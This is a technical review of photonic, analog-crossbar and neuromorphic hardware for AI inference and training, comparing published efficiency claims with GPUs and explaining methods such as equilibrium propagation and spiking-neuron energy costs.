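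### PACE and the analog optical computer

Lightelligence, a Chinese company, designed PACE for Ising problems, in which each variable must be +1 or −1. Each pair of variables has a positive or negative number, which is added to the total if the two variables match and subtracted if they differ. The task is to find the combination of values with the highest total. Planners can express many logistics problems this way, but even 64 variables allow about 2 × 10¹⁹ combinations.

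PACE searches by repeating one multiplication. It encodes 64 variables as beams that are either on or off and sends them through a 64×64 array of optical weights. Electronics compare each of the 64 sums with a threshold to set the next on-off values, and the cycle repeats until the values settle. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) reports that a cycle takes as little as 3 nanoseconds. Its results are measurements of the complete system. A reviewer quoted in Lightelligence's *Nature Publishes Xizhi Technology's Optoelectronic Hybrid Computing Achievement* (2026) called this unusual in a field that often extrapolates from small demonstrations.

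Dumé (2025) writes in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* that PACE solves an Ising problem in 5 nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. Since 5 nanoseconds is less than two of PACE's cycles, it is probably the time for one step rather than a whole solution. GPUs are also poor at tiny tasks in which each step must wait for the last, so a fairer comparison is with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), an electronic chip with circuits that users can rearrange. In 2020, *Heuristic recurrent algorithms for photonic Ising machines* reported an FPGA that took 63 nanoseconds per step on a problem with 100 variables. PACE is about 20 times faster than that, on a smaller problem.

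Lightelligence launched PACE in 2021 and followed it in March 2025 with Tianshu, a card with a 128×128 optical matrix that plugs into an ordinary server. The company says Tianshu has run complex commercial models and responds faster than GPUs for certain algorithms.

Microsoft's analog optical computer also repeats a multiplication, but without digitising the result each time. Sixteen LEDs shine through a grid of pixels that hold the weights, and 16 detectors add up the light. Analog circuits apply the nonlinear function and feed the result back to the LEDs. Each pass takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the loop repeats until the signals stop changing and an ADC reads them. Each pass pulls the signals towards the same final state, which counteracts noise.

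In *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025) used a very small optical computer to classify images of handwritten digits and clothing. It used 256 optical weights at 9-bit precision, or 4,096 when it ran 16 small networks in turn. In the 256-weight network, a digital layer with 12,544 weights first reduced each image to 16 numbers. The computer also found the best possible set of transactions to settle from 46 simulated financial transactions among 37 parties.

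The projected 500 trillion operations per joule is for a design with 100 million weights in 25 modules, running at 2 gigahertz on 800 watts. It would do 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 15 million times as many as the prototype. Kalinin and colleagues think such machines could hold up to 2 billion weights in 1,000 modules. At 2 million weights per module, the 550 billion weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra would need 275,000 modules. The network would also have to reach its answer by repeating the same layer, which most current language models don't do.

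### DUET

DUET handles attention, which many optical designs cannot do efficiently. To multiply a by b, it drives a heater in one branch of the circuit with a + b and a heater in the other with a − b. Each heater delays the light in proportion to the square of its voltage, so the difference in delay between the branches gives the product. The time-multiplexed crossbar uses the same formula, but its detectors do the squaring. DUET adds up products by passing the light through several heaters in a row, and both numbers in each product can be negative.

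Ning, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence*, used 5-bit numbers on their photonic chip because noise made higher precision useless. The chip correctly classified 90.24% of clothing images and 93.71% of German traffic signs, within 1 to 2 percentage points of 32-bit digital versions. It also did the two main attention multiplications in a language model with 25.8 million weights, while digital processors did the rest. The model's text stayed on topic but contained grammatical and factual errors, which the researchers attribute to its small size and limited training data.

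The heaters can take only 12,500 sets of inputs a second, and each cell multiplies four pairs of numbers at a time. In one experiment, the chip applied 3×3 filters to a 336×252 colour photograph. At that rate, a single cell would need at least a minute to apply one such filter.

The projected efficiency assumes larger cells and a type of modulator that can run roughly a million times faster. These modulators don't follow the square law exactly, so the design would need four readings to extract each product. Even if all this worked, DUET's efficiency with fixed weights would fall between Rubin's 8-bit and 4-bit efficiency. In attention, the task that sets DUET apart, it would fall below Rubin's 8-bit efficiency. The converters and amplifiers would use most of the power.

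Other recent systems are better engineered but still small. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes one that fits a standard server rack and connects to PyTorch, which many developers use for neural networks. Its optical core has nine inputs and three outputs, so it has 27 weights.

### Language models and planned products

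Lumai (2026), a company founded on research at the University of Oxford, has announced a server that runs Meta's Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights in real time. An optical engine does the core mathematical operations, and digital chips handle control and software. Lumai claims energy savings of up to 90% over conventional systems, but in its announcement it doesn't name a GPU for comparison or give the precision or the number of tokens per second. ServerNews reported in *Lumai анонсировала «оптические» ИИ-серверы Iris с фотонными ускорителями инференса* that the accelerator's technical details were still undisclosed. Customers can now evaluate the server, so better evidence may follow.

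Lumai recommends its technology for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the prompt. Like training, prefill uses each weight fetched from memory for many tokens, so it benefits more from fast multiplication than generating the answer does.

Neurophos, a startup in Austin, Texas, is also planning a chip for prefill, but has not yet produced it. Jacobs reports in *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power* that the chip, the Tulkas T100, is supposed to reach 470 petaFLOPS, or 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, on 1 to 2 kilowatts. Neurophos says its modulators are about 10,000 times smaller than standard ones, which would let a 1,000×1,000 core fit into 25 square millimetres. A core of that size built with the microrings described earlier would need 900 square millimetres. If Neurophos can manufacture its modulators, they would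 remove one of the main obstacles to wide optical cores.

The claim of 470 petaFLOPS is harder to follow. At the planned 56 gigahertz, one core would do about 112 petaFLOPS, so reaching 470 would take four cores or a different way of counting. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia’ya optik rakip* gives different figures, 235 peta-operations a second on 675 watts. Neurophos is still testing a proof-of-concept chip and expects full production no earlier than mid-2028, with first shipments in the thousands, according to TechRadar's *This startup, backed by Bill Gates, is looking to transform computing*. Its chief executive imagines racks of these chips working beside NVIDIA's.

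The German company Q.ANT also pairs optics with GPUs. In November 2026 it ran a language model on an AMD GPU and its own optical processor, which performed Fourier transforms in place of a computationally demanding part of attention. A Fourier transform rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves, which mixes information from every position. Attention also mixes information across positions, but more selectively. The demonstration showed that the method works, but *ИИ-модель запустили на оптическом процессоре* (2026) notes that Q.ANT published no comparison of speed or energy. Commercial systems are due in the second half of 2027, according to *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light* (Peddie, 2026).

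### Carrying data by light

Optical links are much further along than optical processors because their task is simpler. A modulator at one end switches a beam between a few levels of brightness, and a detector at the other identifies which level has arrived and turns it back into bits. This removes small errors in brightness, which in an analog calculation would become errors in the answer. Links also replace electrical connections that need their own transmitters and receivers. One fibre can carry many wavelengths, and light fades far less over distance than a fast electrical signal in copper.

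Moving data takes a lot of energy in GPU systems, according to heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*, so AI data centres need a more efficient way to do it now. NVIDIA's optical network switches meet this need without changing how the GPUs calculate.

Lightmatter chose the same market. In the article announcing its processor, the company describes that work as a look ahead and says that today "the problem to solve is interconnecting millions of chips". It also says that scalable memory for such processors remains an unsolved problem. Links don't need this new memory because the chips at both ends keep their own, and customers can keep using the GPUs and most of the software they already have. In 2025 Lightmatter showed four racks of production hardware for its Passage links. One link carried 16 wavelengths in both directions and had eight times the bandwidth density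 of existing products, according to Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next*.

News reports sometimes blur the difference between optical links and optical processors. In July 2026, *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) described a Peking University system that made inference over 100 times faster with a ninth of the usual computing resources. Electronic FPGAs did the computing, and optical transceivers connected them at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, less than 2% of the rate at which a Rubin GPU can exchange data with others in its rack. Link speed alone therefore can't explain the gain, and the team also used algorithms designed for the system. The system is a promising way to connect modest chips, but it isn't evidence that light can replace electronic arithmetic.

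### Uses that suit optics

Optical processors do best when the data already arrives as light. In telecommunications, for example, fibre-optic networks often encode bits in the phase of a light wave, which a receiver then has to decode. *Spatial‐Wavelength Multiplexing Error‐Controlled Photonic Analog Computing System* describes a chip in which a single microring decoded five such signals at once, each carrying 25 gigabits a second on its own wavelength. The chip used no more power for five signals than for one, whereas an electronic processor would have to do more work for each extra signal. In theory, the same ring could handle 109 signals.

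Cameras have the same advantage, and many of them need only one fixed model. Chen and colleagues lit a scene with a phone's flashlight, and ACCEL still judged the direction of a moving vehicle correctly in 85 of 100 tests. Researchers at the University of Sydney built a neural network directly into tiny optical structures and used it to classify more than 10,000 medical images. Its accuracy was between 90% and 99%, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Najnowszy chip fotoniczny deklasuje tradycyjne procesory. To przełom w AI?*. Fixed weights save energy even in a processor that can change them. DUET's projected efficiency roughly doubles when its weights stay the same. Data centres could benefit in prefill, where a popular model uses the same weights for many prompts, provided the optical hardware can hold enough of the weights.

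Some optimisation problems also suit optics, since the processor uses one matrix many times and can tolerate noise. Noise can even help by freeing a search that is stuck on a solution better than all similar ones but not the best overall. PACE's operators adjust the noise for this reason.

Better algorithms may bring some of the same gains on ordinary chips. Kalinin and colleagues got their best results on large problems from a digital simulation of their machine. The simulation was up to 1,000 times faster than Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, on most of the hard problems they tried. Problem size is another limit, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of variables. The researchers estimate that reconstructing a typical MRI scan would take around 20,000 variables at a time, or 400 million weights, compared with the 4,096 weights in PACE.

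## Can a neural network be trained on analog hardware?

Researchers have trained neural networks on optical and analog electronic hardware, but only on very small tasks or with a lot of help from digital computers. One of the largest experiments used light to help train a language model with 1.07 billion weights, and the training took about ten times as long as ordinary training on a GPU. Training methods differ in how much of the work the analog device does, and that share limits what even a perfect device could save.

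### Why training is harder than inference

*In Situ Training of Optical Neural Networks by Coding Agents* (Oguz, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical failure. In its optical network, laser light bounces between a mirror and a screen of adjustable pixels. Several hundred thousand of these pixels act as weights, and the network sorts handwritten 0s, 1s and 2s. In a simulation of the ideal device, the network classified 98% of test digits correctly. With the same settings, the real device classified only 35% correctly, barely better than guessing, probably because of slight misalignments and distortions of the beam.

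For inference, engineers can correct such errors once and then leave the weights alone. Training is harder because backpropagation needs an accurate description of how the device turns inputs into outputs. A GPU's program provides that description, but for an analog device, engineers have to build one from measurements. They can avoid this by changing one weight slightly, running the network again and measuring how the loss changes. But a network with a million weights would need a million runs for a single update, as Guo, Braun and colleagues (2026) note in *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning*.

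The backward pass causes further problems. It reuses each layer's inputs, but in an analog device these are voltages or light beams that soon disappear, so the hardware must usually measure and store them. Many components also work in only one direction, so error signals can't travel back through them. Finally, inaccuracies in the many tiny weight changes affect all later passes. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making Analog Training Scale* that the usual corrections for analog inaccuracies are tailored to a finished model, so they don't carry over to training unchanged.

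### Memory crossbars

A memory crossbar, the electronic counterpart of an optical core, is a grid of wires with a small resistive device at each crossing. Each device stores a weight as its conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. To repeat the earlier optical example, suppose 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 volts drive three devices with conductances of 0.5, 0.25 and 1 millisiemens. Current equals voltage times conductance, so the devices pass 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 milliamperes. These currents flow into a shared wire and add up to 0.8 milliamperes. For negative weights, the circuit subtracts the current through a reference device.

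Engineers call this in-memory computing, because the arithmetic happens inside the memory and the weights never have to move. Some studies put its energy efficiency at tens or hundreds of times that of digital chips, although crossbars need DACs and ADCs just as optical cores do. Crossbars can also run backwards using the same stored weights. Applying the error signals to the output wires and reading the currents on the input wires gives GWᵀ, the error signal for the layer below.

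Crossbars are still small. The largest hold about a million weights in one array and fewer than 100 million on a chip with several arrays, according to Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Physical Foundation Models*. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion weights, which would need more than 5,500 such chips but fit on two Rubin GPUs when stored in 4-bit form.

Changing the weights is the hardest part. A controller raises or lowers a conductance with short electrical pulses, and one pulse is the smallest change it can make. The effect of a pulse depends on the device's current state, and upward and downward pulses often have unequal effects. If an upward pulse always added 0.0012 to a weight and a downward pulse always removed 0.0008, a thousand pairs of pulses that should cancel out would raise the weight by 0.4. *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking* (2026) describes how this unevenness causes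 a systematic drift during training. The devices also have a limited range, their conductance fluctuates, and repeated writing wears them out. The example run in the first section updated its weights a million times in 14 days. Wright and colleagues call both accurate programming and write endurance long-standing challenges.

Wu and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using digital circuits to calculate the weight gradients and run the optimizer. Their design uses crossbars for the forward pass and for sending errors backwards. A digital buffer adds up the changes to each weight until they amount to at least one pulse. If a pulse changes a weight by 0.001 and each update is 0.0003, the buffer holds 0.0012 after four updates. The controller then sends one pulse and keeps the remaining 0.0002 in the buffer. It doesn't check the result of the pulse, because later passes use the actual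 conductance and training can correct moderate errors.

Gradients need digital precision because most of their terms cancel. If one training example contributes +10.0 to a gradient and another contributes −9.9, the total is 0.1, so a 1% error in either term is about as large as the total itself. In a small digital test, 8-bit weights or activations hardly changed the final loss, but 8-bit gradients badly disrupted training.

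With this design, the team trained Transformers, the usual type of language model, with up to 123.6 million weights, whereas most earlier studies had stopped at a few million. The team simulated the crossbars using measurements of real devices. Across five model sizes, the loss fell in proportion to N^(−0.231), where N is the number of weights, compared with N^(−0.238) for digital training. Making the model ten times larger would therefore cut the loss by 41% instead of 42%. The analog models had a higher loss at every size, but if both trends continued for another thousandfold increase in size, the ratio between the losses would grow by only about 5%. This is encouraging, but five simulated sizes are not much evidence, and problems may appear only at larger scale. In the 4-bit digital training described earlier, the instability appeared only in a larger model on a longer run.

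Even a perfect version of this design would have a limited advantage. Training takes three multiplications per layer, and the design leaves one, XᵀG, to digital circuits. If the crossbars used no time or energy, the total time and energy for these multiplications would fall at most threefold. The design would also save little memory, because a 32-bit buffer takes up as much digital memory as the 32-bit weights it replaces.

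### Dividing the work

The review *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) describes an ideal training method that would need no mathematical model of the device, use less time and energy than digital training, and tolerate noise and differences between devices. It finds that no known method fully achieves even one of these aims. The main methods divide the work of training as follows.

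| Method | Work done by the analog device | Work left to digital electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Digital copy | Inference with the finished model | All of the training |
| Physics-aware training | Forward pass | Backward pass and weight updates |
| Crossbars with digital gradients | Forward pass and error signals | Weight gradients, optimizer and buffer |
| Optical backpropagation | Forward pass, error signals and gradient measurements | Usually the nonlinear functions and weight updates |
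| Optical feedback alignment | Random multiplication of the error | Forward pass, weight gradients and updates |
| Equilibrium propagation | Settling into two states, and ideally the weight updates | Often a memory of the first state |
| Random perturbation | Repeated forward passes | Choosing and applying the weight changes |

### Training with a digital model

The simplest method is to simulate the hardware, train the simulation by backpropagation on a GPU and then set the real components to match the trained weights. Adding random noise to the simulation can make the weights more tolerant of errors. A more accurate simulation can also help. When Oguz and colleagues calibrated theirs with about 67,000 camera images, accuracy on the real device rose from 35% to 96.3%.

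But this approach can never reduce the computation needed for training. Momeni and colleagues note that it is usually much less efficient than training an ordinary digital network, because simulating the physics takes extra computation. It can produce models for analog inference, but training them still requires GPUs.

In physics-aware training, the device itself runs the forward pass, and backpropagation then uses a digital model of the device to estimate how each weight should change. Suppose the device gives 0.7, its model predicts 0.8 and the correct answer is 1. The method calculates the error from the device's output, which gives 0.3, and uses the model only to decide how to reduce it. The model can therefore be rough, as long as its gradients point in approximately the right direction. Training also compensates for the device's noise and defects, because the measured error includes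 their effects.

The method has worked on optical, mechanical and electronic systems, including a complex optical network with 10,000 parameters. It is less promising for very large networks. Guo and colleagues warn that small errors in the digital model can compound from layer to layer. The backward pass also accounts for two of the three multiplications per layer, so at least two-thirds of the arithmetic stays digital.

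### Backpropagation with light

An optical device can perform the backward pass itself if light can travel through it in both directions. The hardware finds the gradients in three steps:

1. It sends the input through the network as light and measures the brightness at each adjustable component.
2. It sends the error into the outputs as light, which travels backwards, and measures the brightness at each component again. It also records the light that emerges at the inputs.
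3. It sends in the original input together with a time-reversed copy of the recorded light, so that the two waves interfere, and measures the brightness once more.

If the two waves at a component have heights a and b, the three measurements give

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

The gradient for that component is proportional to this product. The method needs no digital model of the optical part, and it needs less memory because it measures the gradient where the weight is.

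However, the method requires a way to measure light inside the network without absorbing much of it. The network must also lose almost no light, or lose it evenly. That is hard to achieve in the interferometer meshes described earlier, where each splitter can absorb or scatter about 5% of the light. Most versions leave the nonlinear functions to digital electronics, so they have to convert the signals between layers.

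The experiments so far have been tiny. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) describes one on a silicon chip with three layers and four ports. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) describes a newer chip with a 16×16 core that handles positive and negative numbers in both directions. The photonic processor also performed the nonlinear functions, so it ran the forward pass, the backward pass and the measurements for the gradients. This is one of the most complete demonstrations of optical training, but it used 200 training examples and the task was XOR, a toy problem in which the network must tell whether exactly one of two inputs is "on".

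### Random feedback

Direct feedback alignment avoids sending errors back through the network's own weights. It multiplies the final error, e, by fixed random matrices to produce a signal for every layer at once. The signal for layer l is

(Tₗe) ⊙ g′(hₗ)

Here Tₗ is the layer's random matrix, hₗ contains its weighted sums, g′ is the slope of its nonlinear function, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The network can learn from random feedback because its forward weights gradually change until the random signals point in a useful direction. The layers can also update in parallel. However, accuracy is usually lower than with backpropagation, especially for convolutional and recurrent networks.

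Optics suits this method because a material that scatters light at random multiplies its input by a very large random matrix. Training works without knowing the matrix, as long as it stays nearly constant. *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (Wang, Müller and colleagues, 2024) used a commercial device of this kind from the French company LightOn. About a million tiny mirrors encode the error in a laser beam, the beam passes through a scattering material, and a camera with 2.2 million pixels records the result. Because each mirror is either on or off, the researchers rounded the errors to −1, 0 or 1. Each multiplication then took four passes through the device.

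The main test used a Transformer with 1.07 billion weights in 40 blocks. A GPU ran the forward pass, calculated the weight gradients and updated the weights. The optical device supplied the error signals for every block except the last, and ordinary backpropagation carried them back within each block. The optical signal directly reached 330 million weights. During training, the model made two passes through about 1.2 million tokens of film dialogue, with a context of only 24 tokens.

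Optical training took about 20 hours, compared with 2 hours for ordinary backpropagation in the same configuration, and the loss fell more slowly. The model learned to write text that looked like a film script, with speakers' names in capitals and increasingly meaningful words, but the lines had little logical connection. On a separate test text, the optically trained model did best, but mainly because the models trained by other methods had started to overfit the small training set. Because that set was so small, the experiment is weak evidence of how the method would perform on the trillions of tokens used to train leading models.

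The device was slow because it takes nearly the same time for each multiplication, whatever the size of the matrix. At full size it can do 1,500 trillion operations a second on less than 30 watts, more than three times as many per joule as Rubin at 4 bits, but only with a random matrix that can't be changed. The language model needed a matrix only about 2,000 numbers wide, so the device did about 6 billion operations a second, or 1/250,000 of its peak. Training with a context of 1,024 tokens, the same as GPT-2's, would have taken more than a month, compared with about 100 hours for backpropagation.

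The device did better on a climate task whose data had many more dimensions. The researchers trained a Transformer with 134 million weights to predict maps of surface temperature from data such as carbon dioxide levels. Its errors were similar to those of a model trained by backpropagation. A simpler network with 1.3 billion weights outperformed its counterpart trained by backpropagation, but the researchers had chosen training settings that favoured the optical method.

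Wang and colleagues also timed networks of different sizes on synthetic data. With 96 layers of 3,080 neurons each, the optical method took 13.09 milliseconds per example and backpropagation took 13.39. The optical method was still faster in networks of up to 2.7 billion weights. They take this as a sign that it could speed up training for extremely large models, particularly since their device can handle vectors about ten times as long as current models need.

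However, much of this improvement comes from the feedback alignment algorithm. In a network with 100 layers of 4,200 neurons, backpropagation used 26.1 joules per example. Feedback alignment on the GPU alone used 21.6 joules, and adding the optical device reduced this to 19.6. In another test, with a matrix 10,000 numbers wide, feedback alignment still took 1.9 times as long with the optical device as without it.

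The possible gain is also small. Feedback alignment replaces only one of the three multiplications per layer, so even a perfect optical device could remove no more than a third of the arithmetic. The researchers expect it to reduce training time by around 24% at very large scales. That would be useful if the models were equally good, but a better algorithm or a new GPU could easily save more time.

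### Equilibrium propagation and other local rules

Some methods have no backward pass at all. Equilibrium propagation works in physical systems that naturally settle into a state that minimises some quantity, such as energy:

1. The hardware applies the input voltages and lets the circuit settle. The output voltages are the network's answer.
2. It pushes the outputs slightly towards the correct answer and lets the circuit settle again.
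3. Each component changes according to the difference between its two states.

In a network of adjustable resistors, the circuit minimises the power it turns into heat. A resistor with conductance G and voltage V contributes GV², so the rule is

change in G ∝ V₁² − V₂²

where V₁ is the voltage across it in the first state and V₂ is the voltage in the second. If the voltage rises from 0.50 to 0.52 volts when the output moves towards the correct answer, the conductance should fall slightly. Each resistor needs to know only its own two voltages. According to *Lagrangian-based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025), one circuit can perform inference and also find the gradients. *Learning Dynamics in Memristor-Based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) contrasts this with backpropagation on crossbars, which typically needs different circuit configurations for the forward and backward passes.

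In practice, the first state must be stored while the circuit settles into the second. Some experiments have used external memory for this, and others have used two copies of the circuit. Momeni and colleagues report that training by physical processes like this could use 10,000 times less energy than training on GPUs, but that equilibrium propagation would save energy only if it worked without digital processing or external memory. *Lock-in EP* (Tammali and Olin-Ammentorp, 2026) proposes a version for networks of oscillators that finds gradients without separate forward and backward sweeps. This version can train a network from scratch or restore a network's performance after its parameters have been disturbed.

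The circuits built so far are very small. *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (Pandey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest nonlinear circuit built for a closely related method had 32 transistors acting as weights. Pandey, Wu and colleagues simulated larger circuits in detail. One with 1,247 transistors recognised small images of handwritten digits with 98.1% accuracy, and one with 13,664 transistors generated short sentences about quantum mechanics from a vocabulary of 122 tokens. Many of the sentences were grammatical and did not appear in the training data.

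The larger circuit can be called a language model, but only loosely. It took up to seven tokens as input, which an existing digital model had converted into lists of numbers. Both circuits connected their inputs directly to their outputs, so they don't test whether the rule can coordinate the layers of a deep network. Researchers have applied equilibrium propagation to harder image tasks in simulation, including a reduced version of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

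Other methods give every layer its own goal, so that errors don't have to pass between layers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training deep physical neural networks with local physical information bottleneck*, did this with a memristor crossbar chip that can multiply by a 1,024×128 matrix. Each layer learned to keep information that helped to identify a handwritten digit and discard the rest. Digital electronics still calculated all the gradients, but after training each layer, the researchers put its weights on the chip and used the chip's real, noisy output to train the next one. The network reached 96.3% accuracy. Weights trained entirely in simulation reached 96.4% in simulation but only 94.0% on the chip. When one of the chip's ADCs broke, accuracy fell to 73.5%, and retraining the later layers brought it back above 90%.

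Random perturbation removes this need too. It changes all the weights slightly at random and estimates a gradient from how the loss differs between two forward passes. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (Ranjan, Thakral and Sehgal, 2026) uses this method to refine an optical network after digital training. The estimates become less reliable in deep networks because errors build up across the layers. Guo and colleagues limit this by training each layer separately, so far only in simulation. It is unclear whether any of these local methods can match backpropagation beyond small demonstrations.

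### When no two devices are alike

Two analog devices built to the same design always differ slightly. Small differences don't affect a digital chip's output because the chip only has to distinguish 0 from 1, but they do change an analog device's output. Weights trained on one analog device compensate for its particular flaws, so they produce errors on another. *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which weights trained on a physical device were even more vulnerable to such differences than weights trained on a digital model.

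The weights a device implements can also drift from the values they were set to. In earlier work by the same group, a temperature change of 0.2°C cut the accuracy of a microring network from a theoretical 99% to 67%.

Large-scale training combines gradients from many chips with identical weights. If each analog chip needed slightly different weights, this would be a serious problem, because a gradient measured on one chip would be only approximately right for the others. Developers also could not simply copy a finished model onto thousands of chips for inference.

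One remedy is to look for weights that still work when they are slightly wrong. The sharpness-aware training used by Xu and colleagues minimises

L + α‖∂L/∂Θ‖

where L is the loss, Θ stands for the device's settings and α controls how much weight to give the second term. That term is large when small changes in the settings would raise the loss quickly. To approximate this, the method moves the settings a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there and uses it to update the original settings. This takes two rounds of backpropagation per update, which roughly doubles the cost.

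The researchers tested the method on a 4×4 bank of microrings, using a deliberately crude digital model that treated all the rings as identical. A measure of how sharply the loss rises around the chosen settings fell from 747 to 1.2. They report that networks trained offline in this way outperformed networks trained on the device, and that the weights transferred reliably to other devices. The method looks useful for small analog processors in cameras and sensors. Its performance on a large language model is less clear, because far more layers can add errors.

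Another remedy is to adapt the weights to each device quickly. Oguz and colleagues used a coding agent for this, a language model that writes and runs programs. The agent displayed test patterns on the pixels and used the camera images to work out how the device differed from its design. It then divided one region of pixels into 49 blocks, each focusing light onto a chosen spot, and adjusted a few physical settings instead of hundreds of thousands of individual pixels.

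The agent reached 91.1% accuracy on the three digits without earlier notes, and 96.8% with notes and code from a previous session. The second result slightly beat the carefully calibrated model's 96.3%, with fewer measurements and no training on GPUs. Conventional trial-and-error methods with the same measurement budget reached at most 52.5%. More capable language models did better on a second task, so the approach may keep improving. But the agent succeeded by finding a simple optical solution to a simple problem, and a large language model's weights probably can't be reduced to a few lenses and prisms.

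Wright and colleagues suggest adding small digital networks before or after the analog hardware to correct its errors, or making a small share of the weights adjustable. If the devices differed from one another, each might need its own corrections. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that we may have to accept these differences. He calls the result "mortal computation", because what a network has learned is tied to one piece of hardware and lost with it. Hinton thinks this may be the only way to run a trillion-weight network on a few watts, but the approach would require a learning method that works efficiently on hardware whose exact details nobody knows.

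## What do neuromorphic chips do well, and can they train large models?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and neuromorphic chips copy some of its methods to save energy. They keep memory close to where they compute and stay idle between signals, which can help a trained network respond quickly on little power. These methods help much less with training, and the language models that run on these chips were trained on GPUs. *Intel’s Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, uses the brain's 20 watts as the benchmark for a new kind of processor, possibly neuromorphic, that he wants to develop over the next 10 to 15 years.

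### How a spiking neuron works

In a spiking neural network, units communicate by brief pulses, or spikes, and are silent otherwise. The usual model of such a unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps a running total, called the membrane potential, which rises with incoming signals and slowly leaks away. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give one common version:

v(t+1) = λv(t) − V·s(t) + x(t+1)

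Here v is the potential, x is the input and λ is the share of the potential that remains after each time step. The output s(t) is 1 (a spike) if v(t) has reached the threshold V, and 0 otherwise. After a spike, the neuron subtracts V from its potential.

Suppose λ is 0.8, the threshold is 1 and the neuron receives an input of 0.5 at every step:

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
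| Potential | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| Spike | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The neuron fires every third step. With a steady input of 0.15, its potential would level off at 0.75 and it would never fire.

The input x is a weighted sum of spikes from other neurons. Because a spike is always 1, the neuron only has to add the weights of the connections on which a spike has arrived, with no multiplication. But one spike carries very little information, so many networks use rate coding, in which the number of spikes over T time steps represents a value. Seven steps can distinguish only eight values, from zero spikes to seven, which a conventional network can represent with a single 3-bit number.

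### When spikes save energy

A conventional neuron with N inputs performs N multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), unless the hardware can skip zeros. If a share s of the inputs spike at each of T steps, a spiking neuron performs N × T × s additions. An addition takes less energy than a MAC, so a spiking network should use less energy if spikes are rare and it needs few steps.

Moving data often takes more energy than the arithmetic. In *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) include this energy when they compare each spiking network with a conventional one that has the same structure and can represent as many values. They estimate that sending a spike to a neighbouring core takes 3 pJ, because each spike travels separately with its own routing information. A steady stream of data takes 0.25 pJ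 per bit. The table applies these figures to two of their cases, for a neuron with 4,096 inputs.

| | Quiet network | Busy network |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps | 2 | 32 |
| Inputs that spike at each step | 2% | 20% |
| Additions in the spiking network | 164 | 26,214 |
| MACs in the dense network | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Bits per input in the dense network | 2 | 6 |
| Energy to move the spikes | 492 pJ | 32,768 pJ |
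| Energy to move the dense inputs | 2,048 pJ | 6,144 pJ |

The quiet network is much more efficient, with 4% as many operations and about a quarter of the energy for moving data. The busy network is less efficient because it needs more than six additions for every MAC it replaces and over five times as much energy to move its signals. That energy figure assumes that it sends its zeros along with its spikes in a steady stream. Sending each spike separately would take even more energy, about 79,000 pJ.

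Real networks tend to fall between these cases. Yan and colleagues also allow the conventional network to skip zeros, which they assume make up 80% of its inputs. With one time step, spiking then saves energy only if fewer than about 30% of inputs spike. The limit is about 8% with three steps, and 5.7% with five steps and 4-bit weights.

They also measured how often the units of an image classifier were active and used the measurements in their energy model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a spiking version with three time steps used 1.3% less energy than its conventional counterpart, but both classified only about 82% of images correctly. With seven steps, accuracy rose to 93%, but the spiking version used 2.2 times as much energy as the conventional one. It is a serious problem for spiking networks that the extra steps that make them more accurate also eliminate their energy savings.

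Better methods have greatly reduced the number of steps. In *Low Latency Conversion of Artificial Neural Network Models* (2022), a network with eight steps produced about 476,000 spikes per image, compared with 18 million for an earlier version with 300 steps. But the newer version still averaged 0.9 spikes per unit, while only 28% of the units in the conventional network had nonzero values. Spiking therefore replaced each necessary multiplication with about three additions.

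Many published comparisons leave out some of the energy a spiking chip uses, such as the energy needed to read and update membrane potentials at every time step. When *STEP* (2025) included memory access, a spiking transformer used more energy than a conventional one with low-precision numbers, even though its arithmetic used slightly less. *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?* (2023) argues that comparisons also often ignore improvements in the efficiency of conventional networks. Low-precision conventional networks are the fairer comparison, and GPUs already run them well.

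### The main chips

Chips described as neuromorphic work in quite different ways, and one of the best known doesn't use spikes at all.

| Chip | How it computes | Size of one chip | What it has run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 (Intel) | Digital and event-driven | 120 cores, up to about 1 million neurons | Audio and video processing, a language model with 370 million weights |
| SpiNNaker2 (Dresden and Manchester) | Digital, with neurons simulated in software | 152 cores | Brain simulations and small neural networks |
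| BrainScaleS-2 (Heidelberg) | Analog neurons that exchange digital spikes | 512 neurons, about 131,000 synapses | Neuroscience experiments, recognition of handwritten digits |
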